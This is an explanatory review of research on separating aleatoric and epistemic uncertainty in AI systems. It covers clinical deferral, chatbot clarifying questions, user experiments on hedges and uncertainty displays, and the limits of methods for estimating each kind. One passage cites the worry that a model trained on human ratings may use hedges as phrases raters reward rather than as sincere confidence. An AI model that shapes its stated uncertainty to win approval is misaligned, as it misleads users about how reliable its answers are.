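Most clinicians would presumably rate themselves as experts, so the result is mildly encouraging for systems that abstain. But the participants were members of the public, and they had read beforehand that the AI would give advice when this was likely to help. They never learned why it gave no advice on a particular decision. Telling clinicians that a prescribing system lacks data on similar patients reveals a weakness, which could make them trust its other advice less or more. None of these experiments compared deferrals that gave the source of the uncertainty with deferrals that didn't.

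### Who is responsible for a bad outcome

LaRocco and colleagues also suggest that responsibility for harm to a patient should depend on the source of the uncertainty. If several drugs were defensible, responsibility falls more naturally on the clinician who made the final choice. The developer is more plausibly responsible if the model lacked knowledge, because the developer's calibration failed to mark the limits of the system's competence.

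This is an argument, not a survey finding. The clinicians rated how responsible five parties were for a serious drug reaction, from 0 to 5, in four situations. The situations differed in whether the AI had high or low confidence and whether it had escalated the case, but not in the source of the uncertainty. In all four, clinicians on average held the AI company, the regulator and the health system more responsible than the clinician and the patient.

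When the AI escalated the case and the clinician agreed, respondents gave the clinician 0.16 points more responsibility if the AI's confidence was low than if it was high. LaRocco and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians accept more responsibility for decisions made under acknowledged uncertainty. The difference is small and comes from an exploratory comparison without correction for multiple tests.

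The argument also fits poorly with the proposal to withhold recommendations. If a system detects that a patient is unfamiliar, withholds its recommendation and hands over the case, its calibration has worked and the clinician decides without its advice. The developer's responsibility is clearer when the system fails to detect that the patient is unfamiliar and prescribes anyway, but then there is no label to use in assigning responsibility.

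A rule that assigned liability by the source of the uncertainty would also give developers a reason to attribute uncertainty to clinical ambiguity. The classification depends partly on how they build the model, as Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen argued for engineers, so developers would be making the classification while having the most to gain from it. A court or regulator would need an independent way to check it.

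## Chatbots that face an unclear question or lack the answer

An unsure prescribing system can pass the case to a clinician. A chatbot can also ask the user, because sometimes only the user has the missing information, such as what they meant. Conversation therefore adds a source of uncertainty that the house-price labels did not cover.

### Three questions about one street

Suppose a homeowner asks a chatbot, "What did number 12 sell for?" The house has sold twice, for $310,000 in 2012 and $420,000 in 2021, and the chatbot has both records. The only uncertainty is which sale she means, so the chatbot should ask her. A range of $310,000 to $420,000 would be a bad reply, because the house never sold for any price in between.

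She then asks, "What will number 12 sell for next spring?" This question is clear, so asking her what she means would waste her time. Because the price is not yet settled, the chatbot should give a price range and the probability that the sale will fall within it.

Finally she asks, "What did number 14 sell for last week?" The question is clear and the price is a settled fact, but the chatbot's training data ends before the sale. The chatbot should say it doesn't know, or look the price up if it can.

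"About 420,000 dollars, but I'm not sure" would sound plausible as a reply to all three questions, but she couldn't tell from it whether to rephrase the question, allow for a range of prices or check the public records. Some robots already separate two of these cases. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) describes a system by Park and colleagues that asks about unclear requests and doesn't attempt those it can't carry out.

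The mutual information that measures disagreement between models can also measure the value of a clarifying question, if the possible readings of the user's question replace the models. If the user is equally likely to mean the 2012 or the 2021 sales, the uncertainty is 1 bit, and a one-word reply removes all of it.

But asking also takes time. Suppose the homeowner loses ten minutes if the chatbot misreads her question and 30 seconds if she has to answer a clarifying question. If 90% of people who ask about number 12 mean the latest sale, guessing wastes one minute on average, so the chatbot should ask. If 97% do, guessing wastes only 18 seconds on average, so the chatbot can reply, "It sold for 420,000 dollars in 2021", which shows how it read the question and lets her correct it.

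### Uncertainty that a question can remove

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty breaks down in conversations like this one. When the conversation so far contains only "What did number 12 sell for?", the chatbot's uncertainty about the answer looks aleatoric, because no amount of training would remove it. But the chatbot can ask which sale she means, and since her reply removes the uncertainty, it also looks epistemic.

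Adding the view from the kitchen changed the valuation system's set of variables. A chatbot, however, accepts any text both before and after the homeowner replies, so the reply changes the particular text but not the set of possible inputs. Fixing that set therefore no longer determines which label is right. Kirchhof and colleagues follow Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen in treating the label as a choice. The uncertainty counts as epistemic while the chatbot is still going to ask questions, and as aleatoric once it stops asking.

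The three questions show how the possible remedies come apart:

| Question | Would more training data help? | Would asking her help? | Would looking it up help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sale of number 12? | no | yes | no |
| Number 12 next spring? | only to estimate the spread | hardly | hardly |
| Number 14 last week? | yes, if it includes the sale | only if she knows | yes |

Researchers disagree about the first row. *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2025) reports that researchers working on language models usually call uncertainty epistemic when the training data lacks the knowledge and aleatoric when the current context lacks it. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty* counts unclear intent as epistemic, and argues that it makes no sense to call uncertainty irreducible if asking the user can reduce it. A user who saw "aleatoric" beside a chatbot's reply couldn't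 tell whether to rephrase her question or accept that nobody knows the answer.

Kirchhof and colleagues find similar conflicts even when there is no conversation. If only two plausible models remain, and one gives a probability of 100% and the other 0%, epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum under the entropy formula. Researchers who count the remaining plausible models would call it nearly minimal.

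Kirchhof and colleagues propose replacing the two categories with research on what a chatbot should do at each stage of a conversation. The chatbot first has to notice when the user has left out a detail or the task itself. For example, the answer to "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" depends on the country. They cite Min and colleagues (2020), who found such ambiguities in 56% of the test questions in a collection of Google queries. Training on more facts can't solve this problem, because the question itself is incomplete.

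The chatbot then has to choose questions that the user can answer and that would change its reply. Kirchhof and colleagues warn against asking so many questions that the user gives up, covering every possible interpretation in one long answer, or guessing what the user meant without saying so. They add that young or elderly users may need more of this guidance than a programmer who can say exactly what she wants.

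If uncertainty remains, the chatbot should say in its answer which possibilities are left, how likely each one is, why it can't decide between them and what would settle the matter. They stress that this text must match the model's internal state and not repeat a stock list of possibilities from its training data. In *Epistemic misalignment in human-AI systems*, Kejriwal (2026) raises the related worry that people hear a hedge as a sincere degree of belief, while a model trained on human ratings may have learned it as a phrase that raters reward.

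Kirchhof and colleagues support their position with theory and technical results, not with experiments on users. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) also calls for a shift to interactive settings, and notes that most research on language models' uncertainty still deals with single questions and answers.

### The case for keeping the two terms

Kirchhof and colleagues acknowledge some of the arguments against their own position. The terms are widely used, with about one new preprint a day mentioning them in 2024, and readers can quickly tell from them what a method is for. They remain useful during training, when developers choose which examples to collect next. When a program rather than a person receives the output, numbers work better than prose because the program can abstain when the uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

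The distinction also matters to users once a conversation has cleared up what they mean. More questions won't remove the uncertainty about next spring's price, so the homeowner should plan for a range of prices. Last week's price is on record somewhere, so the homeowner should search for it. The argument about clarifying questions shows that two categories are too few for a conversation, because some uncertainty that training can't remove isn't due to chance. But it doesn't show that open outcomes and missing knowledge call for the same response.

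### Misread instructions

According to *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), language models can recognise many ambiguous questions when told to analyse them, but seldom ask for clarification when told to answer them. Giving a model retrieved documents makes it even less likely to ask, whether or not the question is ambiguous.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studies both AI models and the people they work with. In the study's puzzle, a person who sees the target pattern tells an AI which of 24 similar pieces to place. An instruction such as "the pink spiral piece" may fit two of them. When the researchers showed the models the pieces as images, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5 on 16.7% and GPT-5.5 on 6.2%.

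Vaguer instructions made the models report more uncertainty, as they should. Adding look-alike pieces had little effect on reported uncertainty, although it raised the error rate from 19% to 50%. The models tended to choose one look-alike almost as confidently as they had chosen the right piece. A chatbot that misses an ambiguity this way has no reason to ask about it.

To test whether people catch such mistakes, Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 British participants recorded exchanges in which the AI had chosen the right piece only about 36% of the time. Participants, in five groups of 41 to 43, took the instructor's role and could accept each placement, reverse it, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. The last column is calculated from the published averages and treats a response as right if the participant accepted a correct placement or challenged a wrong one.

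| What participants saw | Accepted correct placements | Accepted wrong placements | Right responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | about 43% |
| Plus a precise description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | about 56% |
| Plus hedges on wrong placements only | 73.7% | 36.4% | about 67% |
| Plus hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | about 54% |
| Original message and the AI's board | 64.8% | 30.1% | about 68% |

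The original messages were often vague and sometimes only repeated the instruction, so participants couldn't tell correct placements from wrong ones. Messages that described the chosen piece helped them catch mistakes and hardly changed how often they accepted correct placements. The AI can describe its choice without estimating its uncertainty, which is an argument for replies such as "It sold for 420,000 dollars in 2021".

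The hedges in the third row were a best case that no real system could match, because the researchers knew which placements were wrong. They hedged about half of those and none of the correct ones. In the fourth row, the AI's own uncertainty triggered the hedges, and 69% of them fell on wrong placements, hardly better than the 64% expected at random. Participants accepted 49% of the correct placements that were hedged, compared with 87% when they saw only the description.

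Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good. But the differences from the description alone were not statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that these hedges brought no clear benefit. A participant who challenged every placement would have been right 64% of the time, and only the perfectly targeted hedges and the visible board did better.

This experiment varied how much the AI revealed about its choice and where the hedges appeared, but not the source of the uncertainty. It also measured only what participants would do next. Requests for an explanation went unanswered, so the results don't show whether clarification would have led to a better puzzle.

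### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

The best-known experiment on hedges in chatbot answers is an older one, *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), in which 404 people answered eight difficult yes/no medical questions. Most saw a fictional AI search engine's answers, half of them wrong. For two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no clue to whether an answer was right.

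| Group | Agreed with the AI | Correct answers | Willingness to rely on the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |

First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement and raised accuracy compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges had effects in the same direction, but they were not significant. This is weak evidence that hedging with "I" works better than hedging with "it", because the two hedged groups did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy. Within each group, agreement was lower on hedged answers than on unhedged ones, by a significant 14 points in the impersonal group and a non-significant 6 points in the first-person group.

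The gain in accuracy also depends on how inaccurate the AI was. People working alone were right 74.2% of the time and the AI 50%, so anything that made them rely on it less would probably have helped. In the first-person group, accuracy was almost as high on unhedged answers (73.6%) as on hedged ones (75.7%), which suggests the hedges made people warier of the system in general.

Kim and colleagues varied the wording of the uncertainty, not its source. Their experiment still comes close to comparing sources, since "it's not clear" may suggest that medicine has no answer, while "I'm not sure" suggests that the system doesn't know the answer. But every question had an established answer, and the researchers did not ask participants whether they read the phrases that way.

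Later results suggest that hedging is a less reliable remedy than it first appeared. The puzzle experiment suggests that its benefit depends on hedging the right answers. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), information about the risks of health chatbots lowered trust on every measure, but people remained just as confident in their decisions about whether to rely on a chatbot.

### More detail, less checking

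A display can also mark which parts of an answer are doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* tested two such displays with 192 participants, who answered eight hard medical questions with the help of a language model that got half of them wrong. The participants were split into four groups of 48. One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw one score for the whole answer. The third saw a relation-level display, a diagram of the answer's main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a score for each. The fourth saw a token-level display, which put a shade of red behind each word.

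People who saw the diagram clicked a link in the answer on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for people who saw no uncertainty information. They searched the web on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2%. Elsewhere the paper gives even lower click rates for the diagram group, so that group clearly clicked less, but how much less is uncertain.

Checking less did no visible harm here. People with the diagram answered 64.6% of questions correctly, compared with 65.7% without it, and both groups agreed with about 52% of the wrong answers. The questions may have been so hard that checking helped little. One participant who reported verifying carefully through web searches got only half of them right. Checking less could do more harm on questions that a quick search would settle.

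The shaded words raised agreement from 67.4% to 73.0%, again without improving accuracy. The shading reflected the probability the model assigned to each word, which is a poor guide to factual accuracy. A word can have a low probability because the model lacks the answer or because several other words would have said the same thing.

This experiment varied where the uncertainty appeared but not its source. The estimation method and the display's design also varied. The diagram laid out arguments that the other displays left in running text, and participants may have used those arguments instead of searching the web, regardless of the scores shown beside them.

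Explanations had a similar effect on reading in a fact-checking experiment. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims, each with an AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage and two documents they could open. One group also saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, which pointed to passages that agreed or conflicted. A second group saw an explanation of the verdict, and a third saw no explanation. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

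| Explanation of | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |
| the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| neither | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |

The type of explanation did not significantly affect how often people used the AI's verdict (p = 0.16) or how well they told correct verdicts from wrong ones. People without an explanation read more of the evidence, which may have made up for the lack of one. The percentage mattered more, with participants using 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones.

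The researchers had some reason to expect more from explaining the uncertainty. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), which introduced the method behind these explanations, reports that human raters found them more helpful and informative than explanations from a simpler method, though explanations that raters like don't necessarily change decisions. In the later experiment, some participants called the explanations contradictory and confusing.

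Warren and colleagues varied what the AI explained but, again, not the source of its uncertainty. The uncertainty explanations always dealt with agreement and conflict between passages. None of the groups compared a claim with conflicting sources to one with hardly any, although a fact-checker would weigh the evidence in the first case and look for more in the second.

### The untested comparison

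No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare a chatbot that tells users "your question is ambiguous" with one that tells them "I don't know", although a recent one could easily have escaped notice. *Is That Clear?* (2026) is about a related subject, how clarifying questions affect people's interaction with language models. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) sorts a model's uncertainty by whether it comes from an unclear question, a gap in knowledge or both, so a chatbot could in principle produce either message.

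The experiment would be simple to run. Researchers could give people some questions that are unclear, some about outcomes nobody can know yet, and some about facts the chatbot lacks. The chatbot would hedge the same replies for everyone, but one group would see a general "I'm not sure" and the other would see the actual reason. Researchers should mainly measure what people do next, because the reason is useful only if they rephrase unclear questions, look up missing facts and stop searching when nobody can know the answer. These studies usually measure agreement with the AI, which would miss most of that behavior.

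## Whether a system can measure the two separately

In most of the experiments with labels, researchers chose or simulated the labels. A working system would have to calculate them, and a wrong label can be worse than none. Developers have several ways to estimate each kind of uncertainty, but the estimates are harder to separate in practice than in the formulas.

### How the estimates are made

An ensemble of separately trained networks usually has only five to ten members because training takes a lot of computation, as Wimmer, Sale and colleagues note in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022). *Dropout*, the method used in the second house-price experiment, takes less computation because it trains only one network. It runs that network repeatedly with different parts switched off, and each run counts as a candidate model.

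Disagreement among the candidates gives the epistemic part. For the aleatoric part, each candidate must also estimate the noise. A network that outputs the probability of a sale already does this, but one that outputs only a price doesn't. In 2017, Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal popularised a solution in computer vision, which is to give the network a second output for its own variance. The training data contain no variances to copy, so the network learns them from its errors. With *y* for the actual price, μ for the predicted price and σ² for the predicted variance, training minimises

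$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{1}{2}\ln\sigma^2$$

A larger variance reduces the penalty for a wrong price but increases the second term. Suppose the network's errors on one type of house are typically 50,000 dollars. With prices in thousands, the average loss is 5.2 if σ is 25 and 4.7 if σ is 100, but only 4.4 if σ is 50. The network therefore learns to output the size of its typical error, whatever the cause, so a network too simple for the task will record some of its own mistakes as noise.

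Developers can combine this output with dropout. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), a study of signals from optical pulse sensors, does this and applies the variance formula to the results of all the runs.

An *evidential network* needs only one run. To predict whether a house will sell within a month, it outputs two numbers, α and β, which work like imaginary counts of similar houses that did and didn't sell. The predicted probability is α/(α+β), and a low total means high epistemic uncertainty. Counts of 1 and 1 give the same 50% prediction as counts of 50 and 50, but with much less evidence behind it.

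Other methods measure how far an input lies from the training data, usually in the network's internal representation. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) explains that epistemic uncertainty is then high where training examples are sparse, while aleatoric uncertainty is high where examples are plentiful but conflict.

### Estimates that rise and fall together

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested nineteen methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and CIFAR-10, a smaller one. Twelve of the methods produce a range of candidate predictions, whose uncertainty the entropy formula can split into two parts. If the parts measured different things, ranking the images by each part should often give different orders.

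The methods tested rarely measured the two kinds of uncertainty separately. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between their estimates of the two was between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means both estimates rank the images in the same order and 0 means no relationship. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods. A second formula for splitting the uncertainty separated them no better.

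Suppose a display marks each kind of uncertainty as "low" in half of all cases and "high" in the other half. If the two estimates were unrelated, the marks would match in 50% of cases. If the estimates follow a bell-shaped joint distribution, the marks match in 79% of cases at a correlation of 0.78 and in 96% at a correlation of 0.99, so users would seldom learn anything new from the second mark.

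Some correlation between the two estimates is legitimate, because ImageNet contains relatively few ambiguous photographs and networks therefore have less experience with them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. That ceiling is uncertain because they calculated it by comparing disagreement among human annotators with the networks' own epistemic estimates, and errors in those estimates could make the correlation look weaker than it is.

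Pairing an ordinary network's output with a separate measure of distance from the training data gave a much lower correlation, 0.15. The distance measure was unrelated to human disagreement about the images, as an estimate of missing knowledge alone should be. It was also the best at detecting distorted photographs, but its developers' procedure used distortions of the same type and severity for training. Its advantage disappeared when the distortions were one level more severe.

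Total uncertainty was easier to estimate. Nearly all the methods did well at choosing which images a system should decline to classify.

### Ignorance that counts as chance

Wimmer and colleagues asked whether the entropy formula correctly separates aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. Suppose a system has no idea how likely a house is to sell and treats every probability from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. Its uncertainty should be entirely epistemic, but the formula classifies 0.72 bits of the 1-bit total as aleatoric and only 0.28 bits as epistemic. The variance formula has a similar problem, since it attributes two thirds of the total to chance.

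This happens because most of those probabilities are well away from 0 and 100%. Most of the candidate models therefore represent the sale as a matter of chance, and the formula averages their estimates of the noise. Because the epistemic part is largest when the models' predictions flatly contradict each other, Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures disagreement between models more than lack of knowledge.

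An unfamiliar input makes the aleatoric estimate unreliable for a related reason. A model learns how noisy prices are from similar houses that sold for different amounts. If its training data include no city sales, it can only extrapolate from rural ones. Suppose rural prices typically vary by 30,000 dollars. Every network in the ensemble may then estimate 30,000 dollars of noise for the city house, whether city prices really vary by 10,000 or by 100,000. If the networks also predict the same average price, the epistemic estimate will be low and give no warning.

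A model's estimate of the noise in the world depends on its training data, even though the noise itself does not. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues say it is misleading to claim, as Kendall and Gal did, that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase for inputs outside the training data.

Wimmer and colleagues trained two types of model on growing shares of two image collections, from 1% to 100%. The noise in the images stayed the same, but in three of the four combinations of model and collection, the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty (the part that comes from chance) started high and fell as the training set grew.

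They also trained models to distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones, then showed them near-squares, which are ambiguous, and irregular polygons, which are unfamiliar. An ensemble of ten networks treated the near-squares roughly as expected, but on the polygons its aleatoric estimate rose along with its epistemic one. The other model, which sampled variations of a single trained network, attributed almost all of its uncertainty about the polygons to missing knowledge, but also most of its uncertainty about the near-squares. Each method therefore handled one type of input well and mislabelled much of the uncertainty about the other.

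### Evidence that the developer sets

Evidential networks don't need many runs, but their counts are partly arbitrary. The training data record only whether each house sold. Counts of 1 and 1 predict the same 50% as counts of 50 and 50, so under one common way of training, both fit the sales equally well. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* They also show that a second way of training rewards the network for reporting no uncertainty about the probability, even when it has little data.

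Developers therefore add a penalty for claiming too little uncertainty. Jürgens and colleagues compare this to a budget because the strength of the penalty fixes how much epistemic uncertainty the network reports across the training data. In a simulation, they drew 100 fresh training sets and trained an ordinary network on each to measure how much the predictions varied. The evidential networks' estimates differed substantially from this variation, especially where there were no training data, and changing the penalty over a wide range didn't correct the mismatch.

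The estimates may still rank inputs usefully. Shen and Wornell (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, think evidential deep learning networks are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs. A display could then reasonably mark the cases with the highest epistemic scores, but not tell users that a specific share of the uncertainty, such as 64%, comes from missing knowledge.

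### Several quantities under each name

Bickford Smith and colleagues attribute part of the problem to inconsistent use of the terms. Researchers have used "aleatoric uncertainty" for four things that can all differ: the randomness in the training data, the spread of outcomes in the test data, the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, and the model's current estimate of that remaining uncertainty. They have sometimes used "epistemic uncertainty" to mean uncertainty about a network's internal weights, although very different weights can produce the same predictions.

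Before anyone tosses a coin of unknown bias, there is one bit of uncertainty about the result, and the entropy formula implies that 0.28 bits of it are reducible. That figure is an average over the possible coins and may be badly wrong for a particular coin. Further tosses will remove the whole bit if the coin has two heads, but none of it if the coin is fair.

Bickford Smith and colleagues measured such errors in simple models for which they could calculate the right answer. With few observations, the epistemic score was often a poor guide to how much uncertainty more data would remove, but it improved as observations accumulated. They attribute the correlations that Mucsányi and colleagues found to estimating both parts from limited data. The estimates are therefore least reliable where data are scarce, which is where users most need a warning about missing knowledge.

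The score can still help developers choose which training examples to collect next. In experiments, choosing by this score produced better models than choosing by total uncertainty.

### Replies and newer methods

A high correlation does not prove that the estimates are wrong. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a recent theorem that valid estimates must correlate strongly on complex data where the noisy cases are also hard to learn. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) compared estimates with known true values on 13 datasets. The true values themselves had an average correlation of 0.42, close to the ceiling that Mucsányi and colleagues proposed.

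But a low correlation doesn't prove the estimates are right either. In the same comparison, estimates could be unfaithful even when they were hardly more correlated than the true values. A random number would be uncorrelated with the aleatoric estimate but useless as a measure of missing knowledge.

Claims about newer methods need the same caution. *HybridFlow* (2025) reports that, on three datasets with numerical outcomes, its epistemic and aleatoric estimates have the lowest or nearly the lowest correlation among the methods it compares, but low correlation alone is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) offers better evidence. Its method trains separate parts of a network to estimate epistemic uncertainty from prediction errors and aleatoric uncertainty from persistent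 ambiguity in the labels. On five benchmarks, the correlation between the two estimates fell substantially, the aleatoric estimates followed ambiguity in the labels, and the epistemic estimates responded more to errors and to the amount of data.

This approach depends on suitable training data. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), the aleatoric estimate followed human disagreement only on datasets that included labels for it. Several doctors can provide such labels by reading the same scan, but a house sale gives only one price, not the others the house might have fetched.

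*Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) cites work in which estimates of epistemic uncertainty vanished as networks grew. A system that relied on such estimates could stop warning users about unfamiliar inputs even though it had learned nothing about them.

Even good estimates may add little in practice. Paplhám and colleagues tested their weighted mix of the two parts with fourteen methods on images. Compared with the better single estimate, the best mix typically came only 2% closer to the ideal trade-off between total and avoidable errors by one measure of error, and 6% closer by another.

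### Images that divide people

Aleatoric estimates should be high where the input itself is ambiguous, and disagreement among people is a common test of ambiguity. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) compared eight image models with human annotators. It used 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, each labelled by about 51 people, and 3,572 photographs of faces, each labelled with an emotion by up to ten people.

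The models' uncertainty correlated only weakly to moderately with human disagreement. Correlations for single models ranged from 0.24 to 0.35 on the first set and from 0.41 to 0.55 on the faces. All eight models chose the same label for 50.4% of the first set and 33.5% of the faces, even though people disagreed about them.

Those two percentages exaggerate the problem, because an image counted as disputed if even one annotator dissented. If each of 51 people mislabeled one image in a hundred by accident, about 40% of clear images would have at least one dissenter. Most of the models misclassified only eight of the 5,044 disputed photographs on which they agreed. The correlations are more informative, since they depend on how divided people were.

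Singh and Pakrashi tested total uncertainty and disagreement between models, so their result doesn't show how well an aleatoric estimate would do. Their models also learned from only one label per image, so they had no information about how often people disagree. Mucsányi and colleagues found a similar limit with a wider range of methods, most of which had correlations of 0.37 to 0.46 with human disagreement on ImageNet.

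### Questions with more than one answer

Language models give varied answers both when they lack knowledge and when a question has several good answers. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) tested six uncertainty scores on three sets of questions. The scores predicted errors much better for clear questions than for ambiguous ones.

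One of the scores, *semantic entropy*, measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. For the question "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?", both 256 and 21 are acceptable, depending on whether the user means all the levels or only those before the difficulty stops rising. An error predictor using semantic entropy alone gave the model's answer a 73.8% chance of being wrong. Adding a classifier that estimates whether a question is ambiguous lowered the predicted chance of error to nearly zero.

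The table gives results for the language model Qwen3-14B. A value of 0 means using a score to choose which answers to reject is no better than choosing at random, and 1 means the choice is perfect.

| Questions and score | Score alone | With predicted ambiguity | With the dataset's ambiguity label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| AmbigQA, all six scores | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
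| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| TriviaQA, all six scores | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |
| TriviaQA, mutual information | 0.204 | 0.568 | 0.196 |

The classifier helped in every row, though only slightly once the six scores were combined. It was not very accurate. Given one ambiguous and one clear question, it would rate the ambiguous one higher about 73% of the time on AmbigQA and 62% on TriviaQA, compared with 50% for guessing.

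In the last row, the version of mutual information designed to isolate missing knowledge predicted errors poorly on its own. Adding predicted ambiguity improved it greatly, but adding the dataset's own ambiguity label did not, which raises doubts about why the predictions helped. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded probability is more informative than a yes/no label. The classifier may also have picked up other signs that an answer was wrong. The TriviaQA labels are also imperfect, since a language model produced them. On AmbigQA, where people labelled the questions, the labels did help.

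A chatbot could use such a classifier to decide when to ask a clarifying question, but at the classifier's current accuracy, the chatbot would often choose the wrong message.

### What a wrong label costs

In the referral example, sending a patient to a specialist gained 0.3 correct decisions if the specialist had knowledge the AI lacked, and lost 0.1 if the specialist could do no better. Wrongly labeling the first kind of case "due to chance" therefore loses three times as much as wrongly labeling the second kind "missing knowledge".

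Suppose the label is wrong equally often for both types and the doctor always follows it. The gains are in correct decisions per uncertain patient, compared with referring nobody:

| Share of patients whom a specialist would help | No label, best single policy | Perfect label | Label wrong 20% of the time | Error rate at which the label stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 0.075 | 0.045 | 50% |
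| 50% | 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.110 | 25% |
| 75% | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.175 | 10% |

When a specialist would help most of the patients, even a fairly accurate label does harm, because a doctor without it would refer everybody. The errors may also fall mostly on the patients a specialist would help. Suppose specialists would help half of all patients, but the AI labels half of the patients they would help "due to chance" because those patients are unfamiliar to it. Even if every other label is right, the gain is only 0.075, less than the 0.100 from referring everyone without a label.

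The entropy formula makes this error likely if a designer has the system report only the larger part of the uncertainty. A system that knows nothing about a patient's chance of having a disease would assign 72% of its uncertainty to chance, so the doctor would see "due to chance" on the case that most needs a specialist.

A safer rule would compare each patient's epistemic estimate with those of other patients, since 0.28 bits may be unusually high even if the aleatoric part is larger. The costs also imply that the system should attribute uncertainty to chance only when the probability that a specialist would help is below 25%. Otherwise, it could recommend a referral or report that it can't identify the source.

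### Displays in products

It is unclear whether any commercial product shows users the two kinds of uncertainty separately. Singh and Pakrashi describe systems that select examples for annotation, decline uncertain cases, support clinical decisions or help a car avoid a crash, and each acts on a general measure of uncertainty. They cite research articles for these uses, not product documentation, which is not enough to establish what companies display.
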